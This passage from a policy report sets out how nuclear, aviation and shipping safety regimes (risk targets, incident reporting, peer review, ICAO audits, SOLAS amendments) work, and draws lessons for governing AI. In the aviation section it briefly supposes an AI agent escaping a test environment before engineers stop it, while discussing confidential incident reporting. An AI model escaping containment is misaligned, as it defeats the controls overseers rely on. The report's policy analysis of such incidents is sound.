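400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 per year, or one every 25 years on average.

If accidents occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about 33%. At one in 100,000 reactor-years, the average interval is 250 years and the chance falls to 4%. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* makes a similar calculation from a 1970s US study, which estimated core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a world fleet of roughly 500 reactors would have one every 40 years on average.

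A regulator can't count accidents to check whether reactors meet the target. By 1999 the world's reactors had run for about 8,700 reactor-years, in which a fleet exactly on the target would have had an average of 0.87 core damage accidents. The two best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, exceed that average, but such a fleet would still have had a 22% chance of two or more. A fleet several times worse than the target could also have had only two. A single plant's record is almost useless, because even a plant that misses the target badly will probably never melt down.

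Analysts therefore calculate the frequency of core damage in a probabilistic safety assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which combinations of safety system failures would lead to core damage. They multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures in each combination, then add up the results.

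In a hypothetical plant, the core melts if the plant loses all power. The plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 attempts, so the core melts once in 100,000 years, well within the target of once in 10,000 years. But if a flood that cuts the grid and disables both generators comes once in 2,000 years, floods alone would melt the core five times as often as the target allows, and an analyst who left them out would wrongly report that the plant passes.

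Analysts must also agree on what counts as core damage. Slides by Proske, of Bern University of Applied Sciences, list technical criteria that include oxidation of more than 17% of a fuel rod's wall thickness. They also distinguish damage at full power from damage during shutdown, when some risk remains. Two honest assessments of the same reactor can differ if only one includes shutdown. A target without an agreed scope could lead to the same kind of dispute that METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would cause.

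INSAG's figures are also only advice. The IAEA's governing board did not adopt the report, and its foreword states that it is not a safety standard. Some countries treat such numbers as legal limits, while others use them to guide priorities. Regulators that measure the same thing can still choose different limits. Canada, Finland and Sweden all define a large release as 100 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137, but Canada's limit is one such release per million years and Sweden's is one per ten million years.

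### Accident reporting after Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states adopted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance.

The notification convention requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactivity may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply other listed information as it becomes available, including the likely cause, the weather and planned protective measures. Each state names a contact point that is available around the clock. The assistance convention sets out how a state asks for help and how others reply.

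A requirement to report "forthwith" is still vaguer than the European AI code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days, and the state that had the accident judges whether it could matter to other countries. But officials know whom to call and what to report. As of mid-November 2026, the United States and China had not yet settled either for AI incidents. Governments were also able to agree on these duties quickly because they did not first have to agree on how to build a safe reactor.

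In 1990, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a common scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are level 0. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers. The third criterion lets them rate a near miss that released no radioactive material.

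To place a large release on the scale, raters convert each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They multiply caesium-137 by 40 because it persists much longer. In April 2011, Japan's regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,000 of caesium-137. The total was 130,000 + 6,000 × 40 = 370,000 terabecquerels, above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands.

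The country where a nuclear event occurs normally rates it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, and early ratings can be wrong. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5, and then to 7 a month after the tsunami. A rating is meant to inform the public and does not by itself oblige anyone to act. The Paris Call's signatories could start with a similar scale for AI incidents without agreeing on penalties.

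### A treaty based on peer review

States did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety itself until 1994. That treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, could take effect only after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one reactor that had already operated. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, and none has to come from a country with a frontier developer.

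The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, requires states to have safety laws, an independent regulator, regular safety assessments and emergency plans. It gives the operator of each plant the main responsibility for its safety. These duties are general, but the process for reviewing how states meet them is quite specific.

| Question | Convention on Nuclear Safety | IAEA safety standards |
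|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and when? | States that join, for land-based civil nuclear power plants | The agency, and states in projects it assists; others if they adopt the standards |
| What must they do? | Maintain laws, a regulator, assessments and emergency plans | Follow detailed requirements on sites, design and operation |
| How do testers measure? | Each state decides | Guides describe methods |
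| What is the limit? | No numerical limit | Often specific to the site or set by the national regulator |
| By what deadline? | Fixed dates for reports and answers in each review | The adopting state decides |
| What evidence goes to whom? | National reports to the other parties | Safety documents to the national regulator |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | Other parties; no sanctions | National regulators; IAEA teams if a state invites them |
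| How does the text change? | A formal amendment that states must ratify | Expert committees revise it with comments from states |

Under the Convention, each state's basic duty is to submit a report every three years for the other parties to review, according to the British nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026). The other parties send written questions, which the state answers before a two-week meeting in Vienna. At the meeting, groups that mix large nuclear powers with countries without reactors discuss each report and agree on the state's good practices and remaining challenges. The Convention has no fines or compulsory inspections, so the review relies on professional reputation and embarrassment. Civil aviation goes further by making audits of states mandatory.

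This system worked poorly in Japan. The Convention requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan's main nuclear regulator was nevertheless part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it remained so through successive reviews until after the Fukushima accident. Other parties to the Convention could question the arrangement but had no power to change it.

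### The amendment that failed

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the Convention that would require plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. Its final sentence applied the same objectives to existing plants in order to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements". World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* stresses that the treaty would have made these requirements legally binding. A country with old reactors might have had to make expensive alterations or defend its refusal to make them.

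Two-thirds of the parties voting in spring 2014 agreed to call a conference on the proposal. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), a working group met at least eight times before the conference but did not reach consensus. The Convention allows a conference to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of all parties, but the participants decided to proceed only by consensus. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who presided, warned of "a split, two tiered, two speed, two system regime" with different duties for different members.

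On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It keeps much of the Swiss objective for new plants, which should be designed to avoid early radioactive releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, states are to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in a timely manner. States are to use the principles as guidance "as appropriate", and the declaration neither defines a large release nor sets a date for the improvements. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted* describes its contents as political commitments that the parties could not agree to put in the treaty.

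The declaration did add one useful operational detail by saying that each national report should include an overview of the safety improvements planned for existing plants. This is a political commitment, not a treaty duty, but where a state follows it, other parties can ask at the next review whether the state made the improvements. The European Union had gone further in July 2014 by writing a similar objective into binding law for its members, a smaller group that could accept a duty the whole membership would not.

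### The review meeting of April 2026

At the time of its latest review, the Convention had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 11 parties did not attend, 13 filed no national report, another 11 filed late, and 33 asked no written questions. It warns that this partial participation makes the review less effective, a problem also noted at earlier meetings.

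None of the thirteen parties that filed no report has a nuclear power plant, which makes the figures less alarming. The review still covered nearly all the reactors that matter. Some countries that had plants or were building them did fall short. China filed late, Mexico asked no questions, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, failed to answer the questions it received. Overall, the parties asked 5,481 questions and answered 96% of them on time.

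These numbers measure participation, not whether any question led to a change at a plant. Despite new checklists, the country groups still used different methods to decide what counted as good practice. Only twelve parties had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The agency publishes the others 90 days after the meeting unless the state concerned objects.

The review also has no way to settle a serious dispute over which state is responsible for a plant. Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and tried to report on it under the Convention. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objects that only Ukraine is entitled to report on the plant, and that reports from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant could undermine the whole process. The meeting's report only notes that parties made conflicting statements.

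Even the treaty's scope needs discussion after thirty years. The French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which new types of reactor the treaty should cover. The parties may do so before their next review meeting, in April 2029.

### What AI researchers take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI. Much of this literature concerns weapons and rivalry between states. The works on domestic safety regulation are closest to reactor safety, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. Some recommend requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, as modern nuclear regulation does. Others recommend that developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable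 incidents, and that an external body with a clear mandate and enough technical expertise oversee developers.

The researchers are more doubtful about an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, and software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. AI also changes faster than institutions usually respond, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Many would rather combine functions from several institutions than copy one.

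One study in the review, which examined American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, found that complex technologies require closer cooperation and more trust because each side may expose sensitive information. Peer review of frontier AI models would face the same problem if the most useful evidence also revealed how to build or attack the models.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but the review included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so their authors were likely to consider the comparison worthwhile. Hatz also notes that we cannot rerun history to see what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

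The core damage target would be especially hard to copy for AI. Engineers can define core damage in physical terms and estimate how often pumps and generators fail, but AI developers have no comparable definition of a catastrophic loss of control and little failure data. Unlike floods, attackers who misuse a model can also adapt to its safeguards.

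## Civil aviation

Civil aviation has far more detailed international rules than nuclear safety and amends them routinely, because the drafters of its treaty left the technical detail out. In 2015, by contrast, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety could not agree to add one paragraph to their treaty. According to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 52 states signed the aviation treaty, usually called the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states.

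Article 37 commits states to "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. It lists eleven subjects on which ICAO must write standards, including airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigation, but leaves their content to the agency. ICAO's Council, a governing body of 36 states, puts the standards in annexes.

An amendment to the treaty needs ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states, currently 129, and binds only those that ratify it. The Council can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote of its members, or 24 states. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes and six sets of procedures. *Making SARPs*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes further layers below these, including regional procedures and manuals that help states carry out the standards.

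### From a lost aircraft to a standard

In March 2014 a Malaysia Airlines flight disappeared with 239 people on board, and nobody knew where to search. Governments wanted airlines to track their aircraft over the oceans, where air traffic controllers may receive a position only occasionally.

Accident investigations are one of several sources of new standards, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Once ICAO accepts a topic, an expert group drafts a text and the Air Navigation Commission, the Council's technical adviser, reviews it. States and industry then comment, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, and the Commission sends the Council a final version with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. The process usually takes about two years. The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015, twenty months after the aircraft disappeared.

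According to ICAO's chart of the process, states normally have three months to register disapproval of an adopted amendment. States that don't respond are treated as consenting, so unless a majority disapprove, the amendment takes effect about four months after adoption, and states must apply it four months after that. *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide to the procedure, notes that a majority has never rejected an amendment. The Council can also change many rules together, and it once amended 15 of the 19 annexes in a single round.

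The Council can allow more time when the work is difficult. Airlines had three years to prepare for the tracking standard, which applied from November 2018. A paper submitted to ICAO's Assembly argues that the agency should reconsider how it sets these dates because aviation systems are becoming more complex and interconnected.

The tracking rules include both a standard, which states are expected to comply with, and a recommended practice, which they are only expected to try to comply with. Under the standard, an airline "shall" obtain an automatic position report at least every 15 minutes when an aircraft with more than 19 seats and a maximum take-off mass above 45.5 tonnes crosses an ocean area where controllers receive positions less often. Under the recommended practice, airlines "should" do the same for aircraft above 27 tonnes, over land as well as oceans.

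A state may depart even from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. Article 38 requires the state to notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO must tell all the other states. The treaty gives states 60 days from the adoption of an amendment to notify a difference, while ICAO, in its chart, asks for notice one month before the amendment applies.

If a country's requirements for airworthiness certificates or pilots' licences are less strict than ICAO's minimum standards, other states do not have to recognise those documents. A pilot whose licence records that it falls short of the standards needs permission from each foreign country on the route. A government can reject a standard without blocking it for everyone else, but other governments know about the decision and can respond. An AI agreement that let governments opt out in the same way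 could adopt a common test before all of them were willing to use it.

### An accident under Annex 13

The Chicago Convention requires a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and the crash kills or seriously injures someone or points to a serious technical defect. Annex 13 adds the detail investigators need.

| Question | Annex 13's answer for an accident |
|---|---|
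| Who is bound, and when? | The state where the accident happens, from the moment it happens; it may delegate the investigation |
| What must they do? | Notify the other states involved, investigate, and report |
| How do investigators measure? | By shared definitions of injury and damage |
| What is the limit? | No limit on risk; one death, one serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft triggers the duty |
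| By what deadline? | A preliminary report within 30 days for aircraft above 2.25 tonnes; a final report within 12 months "if possible" |
| What evidence goes to whom? | Details of the flight and casualties to the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft; the final report to the public |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | ICAO auditors; no fine |
| How does the text change? | By a two-thirds vote of the Council, unless a majority of states disapprove |

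The definitions are precise enough for two countries to classify the same event in the same way. An injury is fatal if the person dies within 30 days, and a hospital stay of more than 48 hours is one criterion for a serious injury. An event counts as an accident only if it occurs between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has left the aircraft.

The deadline for the final report is a looser twelve-month target, since a complex investigation may take years. But a state that misses it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident describing its progress and any safety issues it has found. The Seoul commitments did not require a similar statement when Google's Gemini report was late.

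### Why ICAO began to audit states

For decades, ICAO largely relied on states to say whether they followed the annexes. A state that reported no differences from them appeared to comply, even if its officials had never checked.

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. It found that many did not, often because they lacked adequate aviation laws or trained inspectors. ICAO started its own assessments in 1996, but they were voluntary and confidential.

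ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* says that a rising number of accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s led to a universal audit programme, which began in 1999. The programme covers all member states, and ICAO had audited 187 of them by the end of 2024.

In 2022–2024 the auditors used a list of 790 protocol questions, each based on the treaty, the annexes or ICAO's guidance. The questions cover eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation, and test eight elements of supervision, from passing an aviation law to resolving safety problems. If a state cannot show enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark that question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. They close the finding only after verifying that the state has fixed the problem.

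The effective-implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country because it builds no aircraft. If it has satisfactory answers to 490 of the remaining 700, it scores 490 ÷ 700 = 70%. Every question counts equally, so a gap in training records can lower the score by as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

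### Laws without inspectors

ICAO's audits score each state by the share of applicable questions it passes. The average score of the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. In July 2026 ICAO put the worldwide average for 2025 at 69%, which means that after 25 years of audits the average state still fails almost a third of the questions.

Accident investigation, the subject of Annex 13, had the lowest average of the eight areas in 2024, at 56.1%, compared with 82.5% for airworthiness. ICAO notes that it added accident investigation to the audits only in 2005, six years after airworthiness. But it also reports that many states still lack the laws, procedures, money or staff to meet their duties under the annex. A state without investigators can't carry out those duties, however clear the definitions and deadlines are.

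The results for the elements of supervision show the same problem. States worldwide averaged 78.3% for their main aviation laws but only 57.1% for resolving safety problems. West and Central Africa scored above the world average on laws, at 82.6%, but far below it on resolving safety problems, at 35.7%. An assessment of national AI laws could be just as misleading if it counted statutes and ignored whether the regulator could enforce them.

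The wording on staff may be part of the problem. A standard in Annex 19, which covers safety management, requires national authorities to have "sufficient and qualified personnel". But the annex only recommends that states use a method to work out how many people they need and offer pay and conditions good enough to keep them. The most useful details are therefore not binding, although another annex does require such a method for the inspectors who oversee airlines.

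Individual scores can change quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70.2% to 91.5% after an ICAO visit in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* gives Oman 96%, up from 60.5% in 2020. In ICAO's comparison of repeat audits, 50 results improved by an average of 20.8 percentage points, and 39 fell by an average of 15.3. A country's good score from many years ago may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform today. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the audits, sees a need to consider time limits on old results, but ICAO has not decided to introduce them.

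### When a state does badly

ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" if auditors find that a state lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. It cannot ground the country's airlines. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that ICAO shares its findings with all member states so that they can act on them.

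After ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight in early 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new charter flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published a significant safety concern that June, and in December the FAA lowered Thailand's rating, which prevented its airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025.

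The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) provides evidence about safety, but the penalties come from those who control access to valuable markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries' safety oversight based on its own assessments. The European Union keeps a separate list of banned airlines, which sometimes includes every airline that a particular country supervises. Many airlines also require a partner to pass a safety audit, such as the one run by their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), before they sell seats on its flights.

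### Do the audits prevent accidents?

ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number that would have occurred if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number since 1999 is much lower, and ICAO says the audits contributed. But it also credits better technology and other safety measures, and its comparison cannot separate their effects. Nearly every state has been audited, so there is no good comparison group of unaudited states.

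Regional figures also fit the idea that better supervision prevents accidents, but do not prove it. In 2025 Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights, according to Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025*, which cites IATA. North America had 1.68, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. ICAO's two sub-Saharan regions had the lowest scores for resolving safety problems. But countries with little money for inspectors may also have worse runways, and IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of the year's accidents worldwide.

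The African rate is also based on only seven accidents, and two more would have raised it to about 10. Fatal accidents are even rarer. ICAO counted four on scheduled commercial flights worldwide in 2025, one of which caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths. As with nuclear plants, a single country has too few accidents to show whether its regulator is doing a good job.

A more convincing study would follow similar countries over many years and test whether those whose scores rose later had fewer accidents. It could also count near misses, which are more common than accidents, but a country that improves its reporting may then appear more dangerous.

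### Adding principles to a system of rules

By the 2000s, aviation had detailed rules for most familiar dangers, but fixed rules could not cover every combination of route, aircraft and crew. ICAO began requiring airlines and other operators to run safety management systems, and gathered most of these requirements in Annex 19, which has applied since November 2013. Each operator must identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, check whether its measures work, and train its staff, but the annex lets it choose much of the method.

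For instance, an airline might notice that its crews often touch down too far along a short runway. No landing has broken a rule or caused damage, but the next plane could overrun the runway if it is wet. The airline could change its training, require a longer safety margin in rain, and use flight data to see whether landings improve. Another airline with the same problem might instead stop using the runway.

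Airlines' duties to manage their own risks supplement the older technical rules, so an airline with an excellent risk assessment still has to meet the airworthiness standards. Frontier AI regulation is developing in the opposite order, because the European code already makes companies manage their own risks but there are few agreed technical rules for them to meet.

General duties are also harder to audit. ICAO added a set of questions on safety management systems to its audits on 1 August 2026, nearly thirteen years after Annex 19 first applied. It trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that exist only on paper from those that operators use. Auditors still mark each question satisfactory or not, so they need to judge consistently as well as follow a checklist. An auditor of an AI company's safety framework would have the same difficulty, since a risk register may be complete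 even if nobody consults it before a release.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO. The organisation would certify that a country supervises AI to an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would continue to license and inspect companies, so developers would not have to reveal their secrets to a global inspectorate. Countries with little capacity could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

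Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make these trade laws a condition of certification, so that a country would lose its own certificate if it let in AI from an uncertified country. This is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would prefer others to bear the cost of imposing them.

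The threat of exclusion would be weakest against the countries with the most advanced AI, because they would be the hardest to exclude. Thai airlines needed access to Japan and the United States much more than those countries needed Thai airlines. The leading AI developers, however, are in the United States and China. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other members would have to give up American models and many products that contain them, or ignore their own rules. This is a practical concern because President Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

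Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could start and admit others later. A large enough group might have some influence, since American developers want to sell in Europe. But the European Union already regulates those developers directly. It can demand a Model Report from OpenAI without judging whether the US government supervises OpenAI properly, which would be much more provocative.

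The organisation would also need standards to certify against. ICAO's auditors started with decades of standards, whereas Trager and colleagues' scheme depends on a consensus about minimum rules that does not yet exist. They hoped states could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on possible models for AI, notes that formal treaties were more likely to gain support when ICAO was founded, at the end of the Second World War, than today. It recommends focusing more on which functions of existing institutions AI needs, such as ICAO's standard-setting, than on which institution to copy.

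### Keeping reports separate from blame

Under Annex 13, investigations exist solely to prevent accidents and must not apportion blame or liability. States must not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Pilots who expect their words to be used against them may say less, and investigators might then miss the cause.

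In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for passing the warning on to other airlines. The United States set one up in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the event was an accident or a crime.

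AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent. If an agent escapes a test environment and engineers stop it before it does damage, a report could help other companies fix the same weakness, but it could also become evidence in a lawsuit like California's case against OpenAI. The European code does not require companies to report such an escape separately. A confidential channel run by a body that cannot fine or sue anyone might collect many of the cases that companies now keep to themselves.

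Such reports would also have to reach whoever can fix the fault. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for users. Aviation has a similar division, so Annex 13 requires notice of an accident to go to the countries where the aircraft was designed and built, as well as the one where the airline is based. A reporting system for AI could likewise pass reports from a hospital or bank to the model's developer, and from there to others who use the same model.

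The case for protecting those who report incidents is weaker for a company than for a pilot. Aviation's reporting system mainly protects individuals who admit honest mistakes, while an AI developer may have saved money by neglecting its safeguards. If reporting gave the company immunity, it could escape responsibility by confessing promptly. Aviation does not give airlines such immunity. Passengers' families can still sue the airline, and prosecutors can gather their own evidence. An AI scheme could similarly keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to victims and regulators, if companies were required to preserve them.

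## Merchant shipping

Aviation regulators can usually write a new standard in about two years. Shipping took much longer to find a way to keep its rules current, even though the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 had shown how dangerous an outdated rule can be. The ship had more lifeboats than British law required. The law set the number of boats by tonnage, and its top category began at 10,000 tons, so the *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, needed only 16. It carried 20, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died. Inspectors could check compliance by counting boats, but the regulators who wrote the rule had not foreseen ships of that size.

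In 1914 thirteen states signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It barred ships from carrying more people than their lifeboats and rafts could hold, a rule that works however large ships become. The convention also set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic and required many ships to keep a continuous radio watch, because the only radio operator on a ship near the *Titanic* had gone to bed. The First World War kept the treaty from taking effect, though several countries adopted parts of it themselves.

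States then updated the rules mainly by rewriting the treaty. The International Maritime Organization's (IMO's) *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* lists new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, now looks after the treaty.

### Seven amendments that never took effect

The 1960 version had an amendment procedure. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, governments adopted seven sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force.

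The treaty had needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, seven of them from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of all the parties, including two-thirds of the governments on IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. In a treaty with 90 parties, that would be 60 governments, four times the original 15, and the number rose as more countries joined. A government that supported an amendment but never formally accepted it held it back as much as one that opposed it. IMO blames this kind of requirement for long delays in several early conventions.

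### Counting silence as consent

The 1974 convention reversed the default for amendments to its technical annex. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. States normally have two years to object, according to LexisNexis' *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, but governments can choose a different period of at least one year when they adopt the amendment.

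| | SOLAS 1960 | SOLAS 1974, technical annex |
|---|---|---|
| What silence means | The government has not accepted | The government has accepted |
| What stops an amendment | Too few acceptances | Objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage |
| Deadline for governments to respond | None | Usually two years, and at least one |
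| Wait after acceptance | 12 months | 6 months |

The Maritime Safety Committee used this procedure to amend the convention on 21 May 2026, when, with 125 parties present, it unanimously adopted new rules on navigation and radio equipment. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets 1 July 2027 as the date when governments will be considered to have accepted the rules, unless enough object first. The rules then enter into force on 1 January 2028, a little over 19 months after adoption.

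One of the new paragraphs covers the equipment that automatically broadcasts a ship's identity and position. An approved surveyor or testing facility must test it every year by checking the ship's details and the sensor data, measuring the radio signal, and making a test transmission. The ship must keep a copy of the report on board. A shipowner learns from these few lines what to do, how often, who may do the test and what evidence an inspector will ask for.

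The fast procedure does not cover the treaty's articles or its first chapter, on surveys and certificates, so governments must still expressly accept changes to those. The drafters thus made the technical detail easier to change than the basic bargain, much as the founders of ICAO did with their annexes. A state can also opt out of a technical amendment by objecting in time, even if the amendment takes effect for everyone else.

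The tonnage threshold gives large ship registers extra influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so they could block an amendment with help from one or two other large registers. If an AI agreement weighted objections by computing power in the same way, the United States could probably block any amendment alone. It might be more willing to join on those terms, but the other members could not then tighten a rule over its objection.

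Nineteen months is quick for a treaty but slow for AI, where OpenAI released its first model with "High" cybersecurity risk and its first "Critical" one within seven months of each other. For urgent changes, IMO can partly address this delay by letting governments apply a text early. Governments may apply the 2026 amendments to the code on dangerous goods voluntarily from January 2027, a year before the amendments become binding.

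The committee can act quickly and still hold back text that is not ready. At the same session, it adopted amendments on life-saving equipment but removed a new table from them because the table could have had unintended consequences for existing ships.

### What the *Herald of Free Enterprise* added

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains had earlier asked the company for lights showing whether the doors were shut, but managers dismissed the idea.

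IMO governments first added the missing detail to SOLAS in April 1988, with an amendment requiring door indicators on the bridge. It took effect in October 1989 through tacit acceptance. But the British inquiry had found fault with the management as well as the crew, and indicator lights would not stop a company from ignoring warnings about other problems.

The second response was the International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS made mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002. It binds the company that operates the ship as well as the crew. The company must assess its risks, write down its procedures, and appoint a person ashore with direct access to top management. A captain can raise safety concerns with this person, who can take them to the people who control the budget.

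The code leaves each company to write its own procedures, so it is as hard to audit as aviation's safety management rules. Like those rules, it supplements older fixed rules, which for ships cover doors, lifeboats and radios.

### From a 25-year life to a weld

IMO used a different arrangement for the structure of large tankers and bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain or ore. Private bodies called classification societies write the detailed structural rules, inspect ships and certify that they comply. IMO set goals for those rules and began to check whether they met the goals.

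According to IMO's *Goal-based standards*, the system covers oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long whose building contracts date from 1 July 2016 or later. It has five tiers, and the requirement for how long a ship should last shows how they fit together.

| Tier | Who writes it | What it means for a ship's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | IMO | The ship stays safe and environmentally friendly for a specified design life |
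| 2. Functional requirement | IMO | The design life is at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions, and metal fatigue must not end it sooner |
| 3. Verification | IMO | Auditors check that the societies' rules satisfy tier 2 |
| 4. Detailed rules | Classification societies | Designers calculate fatigue damage at critical points in the structure |
| 5. Industry practice | Industry bodies and shipyards | Yards follow standards for welding and workmanship |

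A designer cannot work out how thick to make a steel plate from a goal of 25 years alone. But 25 years is about 789 million seconds, so if a wave reaches the ship every eight seconds, the hull bends roughly 100 million times. Each bend does a little damage, and larger waves do more.

Designers add up this damage for each critical weld. They divide the number of waves of each size that the ship will meet by the number that would crack the weld, and the sum must not exceed 1. Suppose a weld will meet 90 million small waves and could survive 180 million, 9 million medium waves and could survive 30 million, and 1 million large waves and could survive 4 million. The total is:

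90/180 + 9/30 + 1/4 = 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 1.05

The weld fails the rule because it would last only about 25 ÷ 1.05 = 23.8 years. The designer might thicken the plate or change the shape of the joint, then recalculate. Real rules use many more wave sizes and allow for steel lost to rust.

The tiers turn a broad aim into a number that a surveyor can check, and classification societies can improve the calculation without asking 125 governments to amend a treaty. This arrangement depends on tier 2, because "safe for a specified design life" would permit almost any rule if IMO had not specified 25 years and North Atlantic conditions. Most international AI texts have a tier 1, and companies write something like a tier 4, but little exists between them.

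### Auditing the rules

Ship Technology reported that Kitack Lim, then IMO's secretary-general, said IMO had no direct oversight of the societies' structural rules before these audits. Teams appointed by the secretary-general now check the rules against the functional requirements. In the first round, which ended in 2016, IMO confirmed that the rules of 12 societies conformed.

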